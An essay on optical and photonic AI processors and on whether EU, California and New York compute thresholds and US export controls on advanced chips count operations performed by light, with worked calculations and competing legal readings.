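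Lightmatter's processor, Envise, runs ordinary AI models. It has four optical cores, each with a 128 × 128 matrix, and Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* reports 65.5 TOPS at 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of optical power. The company used it to run an image classifier (ResNet), a language model (BERT) and a program that plays Atari games, a much wider range of tasks than any spiking photonic chip has run. On a standard test with small photographs, a version of ResNet kept 97.8% of the accuracy it has with 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, without retraining.

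Lightmatter says this is the first time a "non-transistor-based technology" has run complex real-world workloads at accuracy comparable to digital electronics. The package contains about a million photonic components and 50 billion transistors, and is arguably a digital chip with an optical multiplier inside. The transistors store the data, convert it between digital and analogue form, keep every optical component stable and perform the steps that light can't.

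| | Xidian mesh | PACE | Envise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix | 16 × 16 | 64 × 64 | Four of 128 × 128 |
| Clock rate | 5 GHz | 1 GHz (implied) | 0.5 GHz (implied) |
| Stated speed | 2.5 TOPS | 8.19 TOPS | 65.5 TOPS |
| Precision | Weights 0.82–0.83 similar to target | 7.61 bits | 16-bit block floating point |
| Power | 1.8 W | About 3.4 W with lasers (implied) | 78 W electrical, 1.6 W optical |
| TOPS per watt | 1.39 | 2.38 | 0.84 (electrical power only) |

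### How analogue light can carry floating-point numbers

Neural networks contain very large and very small numbers, and floating point can represent both because each number has its own exponent. A light beam has no exponent, its power can vary only between zero and some maximum, and noise hides small differences. Block floating point addresses this by giving a group of numbers one shared scale, which digital electronics track while the light does the multiplication. *Adaptive Block Floating-Point for Analog Deep Learning Hardware* (Basumallik, Bunandar and colleagues, 2022) describes the version developed by Lightmatter's engineers.

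Take the inputs 600, 150 and −300 and the weights 0.02, 0.04 and 0.01. The electronics find the largest value in each group, ignoring signs, and divide the group by it. The inputs become 1, 0.25 and −0.5, with a scale of 600. The weights become 0.5, 1 and 0.25, with a scale of 0.04. All six numbers now lie between −1 and 1, a range that analogue hardware can represent. The optical core computes

1 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625

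A converter turns this result back into a digital number, and the electronics multiply it by both scales to get 0.625 × 600 × 0.04 = 15, the same answer as with the original numbers. For a matrix wider than the optical core, the electronics repeat the procedure on each section and add the partial results in 32-bit floating point.

The shared scale reduces accuracy somewhat. With 8 bits, the scaled inputs move in steps of 1/127, so a block whose largest value is 600 has steps of about 4.7. An input of 1 in that block rounds to zero, whereas true floating point would keep it. Short blocks reduce the problem because fewer numbers share a scale with an outlier.

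The output is harder to preserve than the inputs, because adding up 128 products of 8-bit numbers gives a result that needs about 22 bits, and a converter's power use roughly doubles with each extra bit. An 8-bit converter would normally keep the top 8 bits and lose the other 14. Basumallik and colleagues noticed that the sums in real networks are rarely large enough to use the top few bits, so they amplify the analogue signal before it reaches the converter and divide the result by the same factor afterwards. Each doubling keeps one more of the lower bits and loses one of the top bits. Using a model of the hardware's noise, they found that six standard networks lost less than 1% of their quality with blocks of 8 numbers. With blocks of 128 and suitable amplification, four of the six still lost less than 1%, and the other two did so after further training.

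The "16-bit" in Lightmatter's speed figure thus describes the numbers that the electronics pass into and out of the optical core. The 2022 design pairs them with analogue values of 8 bits or fewer. Whether the core's multiplications count as floating-point operations, and at what bit length, depends on where one separates the core from the electronics that do the scaling.

### Where a TOPS figure comes from

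Makers of optical processors don't count operations as they happen. They multiply the size of the matrix by the rate at which the inputs can change, and then by two to turn MACs into operations:

speed = inputs × outputs × symbol rate × 2

The symbol rate is the number of new values each input carries per second. In a broadcast-and-weight design, the number of inputs equals the number of wavelengths. For the Xidian mesh, the formula gives 16 × 16 × 5 billion × 2, or 2.56 TOPS; the reported figure is 2.5. Dividing the stated speeds of the other two processors by their operations per cycle gives their clock rates. PACE performs 8,192 operations per cycle, so 8.19 TOPS implies 1 GHz. Envise performs 131,072 per cycle, so 65.5 TOPS implies 0.5 GHz.

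The result is a maximum, and actual use can fall well short of it. The Xidian group based its 5 GHz figure on the fastest pulsing of its lasers. In the CartPole recording, one spike is missing 4,115 nanoseconds after the start. If the recording shows one pass through the 200 situations, they were on average at least 20 nanoseconds apart, and the mesh was working at about a hundredth of its rated speed. PACE has a delay of 3 nanoseconds, which limits it to about 2.7 TOPS instead of 8.19 in a calculation where every step needs the previous result.

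The formula also assumes that the right weights are already loaded. If a core running at 1 GHz needs 10 microseconds to load a new matrix, it misses 10,000 cycles and must then process 10,000 inputs with those weights to average half its rated speed. Large models have far more weights than any optical core can hold, so loading time matters a great deal in practice.

Converting a spiking neuron's work into operations involves even more choice. Xiang, Chen and colleagues report 0.64 TOPS for their 16 lasers. At 5 billion pulses per second, that is eight operations per laser per pulse, although each laser makes a single decision. The Shanghai group reports its chip's computing density in MACs but its energy efficiency in synaptic operations, at 2.75 billion per second per watt. If a synaptic operation counts as two ordinary ones, that is 0.0055 TOPS per watt, about 1/250 of the Xidian mesh's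 figure. The two groups counted different things, so the ratio is of little use for judging which chip is better.

Efficiency figures also depend on which components' power the makers include. PACE delivers 4.21 TOPS per watt without its lasers and 2.38 with them, and *Metadevices that compute* warns that even the lower figure may not cover all the power drawn from the socket. The Xidian mesh's 1.8 watts comes to about 12 milliwatts per heater. That is plausible for the heaters alone, so the figure probably leaves out the 16 input lasers and the electronics that drive them. Lightmatter's 78 watts covers far more of a working machine, which helps explain why Envise looks the least efficient of the three.

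*Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (2026) calls this overhead the "system tax" and attributes most of the spread in published efficiencies to differences in what researchers include. Converters between digital and analogue signals are one of the largest items. In *PICoSNN*, a proposal for a spiking optical processor, Duan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) say converters can take up to half of an optical system's power and area. Spikes would reduce that overhead, since a signal that is either present or absent needs only a very simple converter. *Towards Topology-Aware Very Large-Scale Photonic AI Accelerators* (2026) argues that optics can make up for the converters by doing so many operations in parallel. That seems right for large matrices whose weights rarely change, because the number of converters grows with the number of inputs and outputs, while the number of multiplications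 grows with their product.

### The industry in 2026

Lightmatter has demonstrated the most capable optical processor, but its business is now optical links, which carry data between chips and leave the arithmetic to digital processors. The company opens its article on the processor by saying that the problem to solve today is connecting millions of chips, and that it is "fully committed" to this. Its timeline, *Building What Comes Next*, lists $850 million in new funding, a valuation of $4.4 billion and four racks of production hardware for these links, shown in 2025.

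Lightelligence still sells optical computing products. In March 2025 it introduced Tianshu, a card with a 128 × 128 optical matrix that fits a standard server slot. Lightelligence says Tianshu was its first optical product to run complex commercial models and has lower latency than GPUs on specific algorithms. The company listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in April 2026, and its shares rose about 380% on the first day, as Stan (2026) reports in *China opens photonic computing lab to bypass US chip curbs*.

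In June 2026, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Lightelligence opened the Shanghai Key Laboratory of Integrated Photonic Computing Chips and Systems. Jiang (2026), in *Facing US chip curbs, China launches photonics lab to power AI*, presents the laboratory as part of China's effort to get around American export controls and limits on electrical power. Its director, Zou Weiwen, called optical computing an important route to breakthroughs in computing power, but cautioned that researchers must still overcome fundamental scientific challenges before the chips reach their theoretical performance.

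A second Shanghai laboratory opened on 13 September and focuses on neuromorphic optical computing, which includes spiking chips. Its director, Gu Min, co-wrote the paper on the microring chip. Yu Yan (喻琰, 2026), in *上海启动神经形态光计算与边缘智能重点实验室*, lists manufacturing, transport and communications as its intended uses, with the computing done in or near the equipment. The list does not include data centres for training large models.

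Even the industry's own account lists many unsolved problems. Liu and colleagues point out that AI software, number formats and training methods developed around digital hardware, while optical computing is analogue and sensitive to noise. They also want better manufacturing yields and packaging, and ways to keep the chips accurate over years of use.

### How far this is from training a frontier model

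Raw speed is the smaller part of the gap. At its full rated speed, one Envise processor would take about 4,800 years to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold. Doing so in 100 days would take about 17,700 processors, or twice that at 50% utilisation. An A100 is nearly five times as fast, but AI companies run clusters with tens of thousands of chips, so the number is plausible. Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Homodyne Photonic Tensor Processor exceeds 1,000-TOPS*, report an optical processor more than 15 times as fast as Envise and describe their work as a near-term pathway to light-based accelerators for large-scale training.

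Fast multiplication is not enough for training, though. Envise's four cores hold 65,536 weights at once, so a model with a billion weights would fill them more than 15,000 times over. Training also usually changes each weight by a tiny amount. With 8-bit weights, the smallest possible change is 1/127 of the largest weight in the block, so most updates would round to zero. The system would have to keep a more precise copy of all the weights in digital memory, update that copy, and reload the optical cores from it each time.

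Large language models are transformers, which multiply some pairs of matrices that both depend on the current input, so neither matrix can stay fixed in the optics. Duan and colleagues list this among the main obstacles for optical designs whose weights change slowly. Optical chips can still run transformers, as Lightmatter did with BERT, but they lose much of the advantage of keeping the weights fixed.

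The learning experiments are less advanced than the matrix processors. The microring experiment trained 16 weights, four at a time. The Xidian mesh needed more than 2,000 rounds of measurement to imitate 256 weights that software had already found. In both experiments, a conventional computer calculated every adjustment. A model with a billion weights has about four million times as many as the mesh.

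Optical processors could plausibly take over some inference on models that someone else trained digitally, and hybrid machines might later use them for part of the arithmetic in training. A frontier model trained mainly on optical hardware looks unlikely in the next few years. Frontier training will probably first use light in the links between digital chips, which won't change the number of operations to count.

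## Training thresholds in the EU, California and New York

If a developer trained a large model on optical hardware, training thresholds would probably be the first rules to apply. California and New York both set theirs at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. Whether these laws cover optical training depends on the unit each threshold uses, and on whether officials have another way to bring a model below the threshold under the law.

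### The EU definition

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". It describes these numbers as a subset of the real numbers that computers "typically" represent with a fixed-length integer and an exponent.

The definition's term "mathematical operation" covers optical multiplication, since multiplication is a mathematical operation whether a transistor or a microring performs it. The word "involving" ties the operation only loosely to floating-point numbers. In Lightmatter's Envise processor, floating-point numbers enter and leave the optical core, and light multiplies scaled versions of them in between, so the multiplication can fairly be described as involving floating-point numbers. That description fits SEPhIA less well, because its signals never become binary numbers inside the network.

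The word "typically" in the definition suggests that the storage format is usual but not required. On that interpretation, 6.25 is a floating-point number whether a chip stores it as bits or a beam carries it as 6.25 milliwatts. But a beam's power can take any value up to its maximum, including values that no fixed-length integer can express. An analogue quantity is therefore not confined to the definition's subset of real numbers, although any digital converter's reading of it is.

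The definition doesn't mention integer arithmetic. The number 5 fits the description of a floating-point number because it equals 5 × 2⁰, but a chip that computes with integers doesn't store it in floating-point format. Excluding optical arithmetic because of its format would mean excluding digital integer arithmetic too, and a developer could then avoid the threshold by using integer arithmetic on ordinary chips.

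These words are still current. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, made many changes to the AI Act, but its only changes to Article 3 were to rewrite the definition of a safety component and add two definitions for smaller companies. It did not amend the threshold or the criteria in Annex XIII.

### The 10²⁵ presumption and the routes around it

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose AI model carries "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have them once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack, but can contest the classification. The European Commission has had the power to impose fines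 since 2 August 2026.

A model can also receive the same classification without a FLOP count. It qualifies if benchmarks or other technical tools show that it has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. A developer who trained a leading model on optical chips and reported zero FLOP would therefore escape the presumption but could still have the duties that come with the classification.

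When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the EU AI Act. One is the amount of training computation, either measured in FLOP or "indicated by a combination of other variables", such as the estimated cost, duration or energy use of the training. The automatic presumption has no such alternative to a FLOP count.

Energy use would be a misleading measure of training computation on optical hardware, whose main attraction is that it might use less energy. If an optical cluster used a tenth of the electricity for the same training, the run would look ten times smaller. Cost could overstate the computation while the chips are new and expensive. Two other Annex XIII criteria, the number of parameters and the size of the data set, are more useful because together they allow an estimate of the computation without any information about the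 hardware. The remaining criteria, which also don't depend on the type of chip, are the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, market reach (presumed high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU) and the number of registered end-users.

A lower threshold helps to determine whether a model counts as general-purpose at all, and so whether its provider has the basic documentation and copyright duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set this threshold at 10²³ FLOP for models that generate language, or images or video from text. The criterion is only indicative. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech. A model below the threshold still qualifies if it competently performs a wide range of tasks, so a capable model would remain in this category even if it were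 trained optically.

### Estimating compute from the hardware

Providers may estimate training compute by any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30%, as long as they document their assumptions. The Commission describes two methods in detail. The first, the hardware-based method covered above, multiplies the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and utilisation.

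One of the Commission's examples is an image generator with a billion parameters. Its developer reported 200,000 GPU-hours of training on A100 processors. With a rounded peak of 300 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the estimate is

200,000 × 3,600 × (3 × 10¹⁴) × 0.5 ≈ 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP

which is just above the 10²³ criterion.

The same method applies to optical chips because it covers "GPUs or other hardware units". At the stated 65.5 TOPS and 50% utilisation, Envise would need about 916,000 processor-hours to match the total from the 200,000 hours on the A100. But this calculation assumes that each operation in Lightmatter's figure is a floating-point operation, which is the point in dispute. A provider who denied that light performs floating-point operations would enter only the speed of the surrounding electronics.

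In a mixed cluster the dispute may not matter much. Take 600 A100s, at 312 trillion FLOP/s each, and 400 Envise processors. For mixed hardware the Commission uses a weighted average of the peak speeds:

(600 × 312 + 400 × 65.5) / 1,000 = 213.4 trillion FLOP/s

Counting the optical processors as zero lowers the average to 187.2. The higher figure is 14% above that, well within the 30% the Commission tolerates, but that margin is meant to cover uncertainty, not to allow hardware to be left out.

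Utilisation is a more practical problem. The Xidian group's optical mesh seems to have run at about a hundredth of its rated speed in its recorded test, so a provider who assumed 50% utilisation would overstate the computation about fiftyfold. A spiking chip's peak speed can itself vary by far more than 30%, depending on whether the maker counts synaptic operations or MACs.

### Estimating compute from the model

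The architecture-based method multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in a full pass, forward and backward. For standard large language models, this is the rule of six operations per parameter per token. The Commission applies it to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

This calculation has no term for the chip, so the estimate would still be 7.5 × 10²² if optical hardware had done every multiplication. A provider with such hardware could use this method without stating how many operations per second a weight bank performs.

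The method works less well for spiking networks. The factor of six assumes that every weight takes part in every pass, so the provider would have to decide whether to count silent connections. In the earlier example, that choice changed the total by a factor of 40. Digital spiking chips have the same problem, so it comes from spiking rather than optics.

The Commission's count ignores precision, so optical signals don't need a bit length. But its guidelines contain no instructions for analogue devices. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* covers the Commission's guidelines up to July 2026 and lists none newer than these for general-purpose models.

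### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. Before releasing such a model, developers must publish a report on its intended uses and restrictions. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

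The wording comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* notes that the order ceased to apply on 20 January 2025. California legislators had already borrowed the wording for SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. That bill combined the 10²⁶ figure with a training cost above $100 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. SB 53 dropped the cost test and kept the unit.

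SB 53 does not define "integer operation" or "floating-point operation", so the terms take their ordinary meaning. An engineer would normally understand them as the two kinds of arithmetic in a digital processor, and an analogue optical multiplication is not obviously either one.

"Integer" may nevertheless describe some optical processors better than "floating-point" does. The converters that feed an 8-bit optical core work in whole steps, for example from −127 to 127. When the core multiplies an input of 50 steps by a weight of 20 steps, both values are integers, and so is the result that a converter reads out. The multiplication itself is analogue and slightly inexact, but its purpose is to multiply two whole numbers.

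This argument is weaker for a spiking design such as SEPhIA. A spike corresponds to 1 or 0, but the weight it multiplies can take any value in a continuous range, so only one factor is an integer. The product goes straight into an analogue neuron without becoming a digital number.

California has no equivalent of the EU's other routes. A model below 10²⁶ operations is not a frontier model under SB 53, however capable it is. The meaning of "operations" therefore matters more in California than in the EU.

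### How New York narrowed its wording

New York began with a broader unit. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the governor signed it in December 2025, used 10²⁶ "computational operations" together with a test of more than $100 million in computing costs. An optical multiplication would easily fit the term "computational operation", since it does not specify a number format. Even so, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explained the term to clients as meaning FLOP, which suggests that lawyers readily treat the two as the same.

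Governor Hochul signed the act with the broader wording on condition that lawmakers amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The new definition, which IRMI reproduces, uses the same phrase as California's, "integer or floating-point operations". MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* also reports that the final version follows California on which models it covers. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the original unit will never apply to any developer.

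Penalties under New York's amended RAISE Act are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amendment also replaced the state's test for a large developer with California's $500 million revenue test. Optical hardware now raises the same question in both states, though their courts could answer it differently.

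### The strict reading

On a strict reading, light performs no floating-point or integer operations because it contains no numbers of either kind. Only the digital electronics around the optical core would add to the total.

The best argument for this reading is that legislators chose a technical term, and a court should give it some effect. If every physical process equivalent to multiplication counted, the words "involving floating-point numbers" would add nothing to the EU's definition. The California and New York definitions list two number types, which normally excludes a third. New York's legislators also replaced a phrase broad enough to cover analogue hardware with a narrower one, which strengthens the argument. However, they evidently did so to match California, and nothing suggests that they were thinking about analogue chips.

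The strict reading also makes the law more predictable. Companies face fines, so they need to know in advance whether a law applies to them. Engineers agree on what counts as a digital operation, but the count for an analogue device depends on its maker's convention, and no regulator has chosen one.

Finally, legislators expected to revise these laws. In SB 53's findings, California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies or models that are behind the frontier may become dangerous, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". A court could reasonably conclude that the legislature should fill any gaps.

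### The functional reading

Under a functional reading, the mathematical operations in a training run count whatever device performs them. An optical core with a 128 × 128 matrix performs 32,768 operations per cycle, the same number a digital core would perform for that multiplication.

The strongest textual support for counting optical computation toward the thresholds is that these laws use FLOP as a unit of measurement. Article 51 refers to the "amount of computation" used for training, measured in FLOP, and SB 53 refers to a "quantity of computing power". An amount of optical computation can be expressed in FLOP, just as an electric motor's power can be expressed in horsepower. The weak point in the analogy is that horsepower converts to watts at a fixed rate, whereas nobody has fixed a rate between optical products and FLOP. The conversion is fairly obvious for an optical matrix processor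 but not for a spiking network.

The purpose of the EU threshold also supports counting optical training. In Recital 111 of the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, training computation is "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". The same training should give a model about the same ability on optical or electronic hardware, so exempting optical training would defeat that purpose. The EU's Court of Justice, which alone can interpret the Act authoritatively, regularly considers a provision's purpose and context as well as its wording.

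The Commission's practice is closer to the functional reading too. Its architecture-based method counts mathematical steps regardless of the hardware. It also ignores assignments (the storing of values), although a literal reading of the legal definition would count every relevant one. The guidelines don't bind the Court or providers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

In the EU, the functional reading seems clearly better. The words "involving" and "typically" allow it, the law's purpose supports it, and the strict reading would also exempt digital integer arithmetic. In California and New York, the two readings are more evenly balanced. SB 53's findings refer to the need to track the frontier of AI research, which favours a functional count, but neither state defines the unit broadly enough to cover analogue values. A court would probably accept that a processor with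 digital inputs and outputs performs integer or floating-point operations, but it might well not accept this for an analogue spiking network. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

### Training with light and running with light

The two readings give the same result when a developer trains a model on digital chips and uses optical chips only to run it, since ordinary use doesn't add to the total. SEPhIA's simulated network and the language model that Lightmatter ran on Envise are both examples. A developer can't bring a digitally trained model below a threshold by moving it to optical hardware.

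The readings give different totals if optical chips do part of the training. If optical chips did the forward pass, which takes two of the six operations per parameter per token, and digital chips did the rest, a strict count would leave out the optical operations and be a third lower. A developer could then use up to 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations in training without exceeding the EU's threshold.

The gap would be much larger if light did all the big matrix multiplications. In a core like Envise's, each result comes from 128 MACs, or 256 optical operations. Block floating point adds about four digital operations per result: one to scale an input, two to apply the shared scales to the output, and one to add the result to a running total. A strict count would therefore include less than 2% of the operations. The table applies both readings to a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

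| Where the work takes place | Strict count (FLOP) | Functional count (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Digital training, optical use afterwards | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Forward passes in light, the rest digital | 8 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| All large matrix multiplications in light | About 2 × 10²³ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |

The last two rows are hypothetical for models of this size, because on-chip optical learning has so far involved at most a few hundred weights. Synthetic data could make the dispute matter in practice sooner, because generating the data is inference but still counts toward the EU total if the data aren't public. That total includes the compute used to generate samples the developer discards.

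Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters generates 10 trillion tokens, and the developer keeps one trillion of them to train a new model. At two operations per parameter per token, generation takes 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of the EU threshold. All of these operations count towards the new model's total, including those for the discarded tokens. If optical processors did this work, a strict reading would exclude nearly all of it.

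Reinforcement learning, which SB 53 includes in its total, could have a similar effect. Optical chips could generate a model's attempts at a task while digital chips calculated the weight changes, although the optical chips would need the new weights after each round.

### Who can change the definitions

The Commission can amend the EU threshold through delegated acts, which are binding rules it adopts under the AI Act. Article 51 directs it to do so when developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware make this necessary. Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act by objecting within three months, or six if the period is extended. The Commission's powers run for five years from August 2024 and renew automatically unless either institution objects.

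The Commission can amend the threshold by delegated act, but not the definition of a floating-point operation. The Digital Omnibus restated the full list of provisions under which the Commission may adopt delegated acts, and Article 3, which contains the definition, is not on it. A new definition would require ordinary legislation. However, the Commission can supplement the threshold with benchmarks and indicators, and its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) mentions introducing additional thresholds. One of these could perhaps use a unit that includes analogue operations.

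A simpler remedy would be to revise the guidelines, which the Commission has committed to reviewing when technology or the market changes. The Commission could add a paragraph telling providers to count an optical matrix multiplication as they would a digital one. This would not bind the Court, but it would remove most of the practical uncertainty.

California officials have less power, because only the legislature can change the state's definition of a frontier model. Section 22757.14 of the California Business and Professions Code requires the Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definition. SB 1047 would have let a new state agency set the computing threshold from 2027.

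The department has to favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training starts, and that outsiders can verify. A count based on an analogue chip's rated speed meets all three criteria poorly, because it depends on the maker's rating convention and on how much of the time the chip was busy. A count based on parameters and training tokens meets them better, because developers know both numbers in advance and an auditor with access to the training records could check them without examining the chips.

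## The US export control on advanced chips and its word "digital"

Export controls apply to a chip before anyone trains a model on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports of sensitive technology, lists advanced AI chips under entry 3A090 of its Commerce Control List. Sellers need a licence to send these chips to many countries, including China. The rules also cover some chips made abroad with US technology.

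In August 2026, the main paragraphs of the entry in eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* covered integrated circuits "having one or more digital processing units" and a high enough score. An optical chip can therefore fall outside them because its score is too low or because it has no digital processing unit. Envise and PACE score too low to be covered, but if faster optical processors reached the required score, coverage would depend on whether they had a digital processing unit.

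### How the score works

The score is called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of MACs per second, in trillions. The factor of 2 converts MACs to operations, so TPP is normally the advertised TOPS times the bit length. Exporters add up the scores of all the processing units on the chip. In the official example, a chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second scores 600 × 8 = 4,800. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second gets the same score, and Nvidia's A100, at 312 trillion, gets 4,992.

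A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under the control on that basis alone. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more can also fall under it if its performance density is high enough. Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of certain dies (the separate pieces of silicon in a package).

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
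| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

These paragraphs apply to chips scoring below 4,800 only if the chips are designed or marketed for data centres. An optical chip sold for factory equipment would be exempt below that score.

The speed in the formula is the theoretical maximum, which BIS assumes is the highest figure the manufacturer advertises. Lightelligence's PACE would therefore count at its full 8.19 TOPS, although it runs some calculations much more slowly. An optical chip's theoretical maximum is uncertain because it depends on how fast the inputs can change. A 16 × 16 mesh reaches 2.56 TOPS at 5 GHz and 10.24 TOPS at 20 GHz, a rate that optical channels can support.

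For chips that can process both sparse matrices (mostly zeros) and dense ones, BIS uses the dense speed. Some GPUs are advertised at a higher speed because they can skip zeros, so this rule lowers their scores. Applying the same principle to a spiking chip would mean assuming that every input fires. The spiking neuron with 1,000 inputs would then count as 2,000 operations per step instead of 50.

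### The bit length of a light beam

The formula uses the bit length of the larger input to the multiplication. In a spiking network, one input is a spike, which needs only one bit, but the other is a weight. A chip with 8-bit weights would therefore count as an 8-bit chip.

An analogue weight has no stored bit length, so an exporter would have to choose one. For Lightmatter's Envise, the candidates include the 16-bit format of numbers entering and leaving the optical core and the 8 bits or fewer of the analogue values inside it. For PACE, another candidate is the measured precision of 7.61 bits.

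BIS has dealt with a similar problem in entry 3A002, which covers equipment that converts analogue signals to digital ones. Resolution there means the number of bits in the converter's output, and a note in the eCFR rules out using the "effective number of bits", a lower figure that allows for noise and distortion. Under the same rule, an optical core fed by 8-bit converters would count as 8-bit however noisy it was. But the note applies only to 3A002, and 3A090 has no equivalent for analogue multiplication.

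The table shows the scores if optical operations count in full. The last two rows use the speed of the processor that Zhou and colleagues reported, with assumed bit lengths.

| Processor | TOPS | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 16 | 4,992 |
| Envise, external number format | 65.5 | 16 | 1,048 |
| Envise, analogue values | 65.5 | 8 | 524 |
| PACE | 8.19 | 8 | 66 |
| 1,000-TOPS optical processor | 1,000 | 8 | 8,000 |
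| 1,000-TOPS optical processor | 1,000 | 4 | 4,000 |

Envise and PACE are well below 1,600 under any of these choices. At 1,000 TOPS, the choice between 4 and 8 bits determines whether the chip exceeds the main threshold.

### An earlier version covered photonics and spikes

The first version of entry 3A090, from October 2022, had separate paragraphs for digital and analogue units. It multiplied an analogue unit's speed in TOPS by a fixed 8, so the result did not depend on bit length. Its notes listed photonic and spiking processing units among the examples. To be covered, a chip also had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. A photonic spiking accelerator with 600 TOPS and links that fast would have met the description.

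A year later BIS (2023) replaced paragraphs a.1 to a.4, which contained this scheme, with simpler ones. In one of the 43 public comments on the 2022 rule, a commenter complained that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it. BIS disagreed, but said it was changing the text of 3A090 "to simplify the calculations required". In another reply it said it had worked extensively with its technical advisory committees on the entry's parameters. BIS gave no reason in either reply for dropping analogue hardware.

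BIS had written a rule for analogue, photonic and spiking units and then deleted it, which is the best evidence that "digital" means what it appears to mean. But BIS described the 2023 rule as expanding the controls, and a deliberate exemption for optical chips would fit badly with that aim. The gap looks more like a side effect of simplification than a policy, though exporters still have to follow the rule as written.

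A note to the current entry, however, lists the kinds of circuit that 3A090 includes, among them GPUs, neural processors, in-memory processors and accelerators. An in-memory processor calculates where it stores the weights, and many designs do so with analogue currents, like the crossbar array described earlier. One could therefore argue that the entry can't exclude a chip merely because its multiplication is analogue.

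That argument is weaker than it looks, because the list names types of product, and each product still has to meet the rest of the description. GPUs are on the list, for example, but a slow GPU isn't controlled. In-memory processors can also be fully digital. And the list dates from the 2022 version of the entry, which did cover analogue units, so its wording may have been carried over when the entry was rewritten.

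The note refers to a list of integrated circuit types in entry 3A001 that includes optical integrated circuits. A photonic chip is therefore an integrated circuit for this purpose, and the obstacle to controlling it is the word "digital", not the use of light.

### Three devices

Suppose Envise's four optical cores ran at 5 GHz instead of 0.5 GHz. They would perform 655 TOPS and score 5,240 at 8 bits, which is high enough to be controlled if the optical operations count. A designer could build optics this fast into three different kinds of product.

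The first is an all-analogue chip with lasers, microrings, detectors and analogue neurons, and an outside computer sets its weights. SEPhIA's network would be a far slower chip of this kind. An all-analogue chip has no digital processing unit, so the main paragraphs of 3A090 don't cover it, however fast it is. The best counterargument is that spikes are digital in amplitude, as Tait and colleagues point out. But the weights, the timing and the neuron's internal level are all analogue, so it would be a stretch to call the whole circuit a digital processing unit because its output is a pulse.

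The second product is a hybrid package that combines the optical cores with digital control and memory. Memory, which only stores numbers, and a circuit that only holds heater settings hardly count as processing units. Envise's electronics do much more, including floating-point arithmetic, so the package almost certainly has a digital processing unit.

It is less clear whether the optical operations then count towards the score. The formula adds up "all processing units on the integrated circuit", without the word "digital". Under that wording, one digital unit brings the package within the entry, and most of the package's score comes from the optical cores. The opposing argument is that the entry attaches the score to "digital processing units", so "all processing units" must mean all the digital ones. BIS also deleted a paragraph in the 2022 version that expressly combined digital and analogue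 scores.

The difference is large because, with block floating point, the electronics perform only about four operations for every 256 in the optics, or roughly 10 TOPS in this example. Even at 32 bits, that gives a score of only about 330. The formula's plain wording seems to fit the higher number slightly better, and a cautious exporter would treat the package as controlled.

The third product is an optical matrix processor sold with a digital companion chip in a separate package. The optical chip is fast enough but has no digital processing unit, while the companion chip has one but its score is low. 3A090 doesn't add the scores of two integrated circuits. The entries for complete computers and circuit boards don't either, because they depend on whether the product contains a circuit that meets the 3A090 limits by itself. The control would therefore not cover the pair, although it does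 the same work as the hybrid.

If the maker put both chips in one package, the result would probably change. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) treats chiplets, small circuits designed to work together in a package, as parts of one product for calculating die area. The foundry rules likewise refer to the "final packaged IC".

Splitting the processor to avoid a licence would use up some of the energy that the optics save, because large amounts of data would have to move between packages. Each core takes in 128 numbers and puts out 128 per cycle. At 5 GHz and 8 bits per number, four cores would exchange about 5 terabytes per second with the companion.

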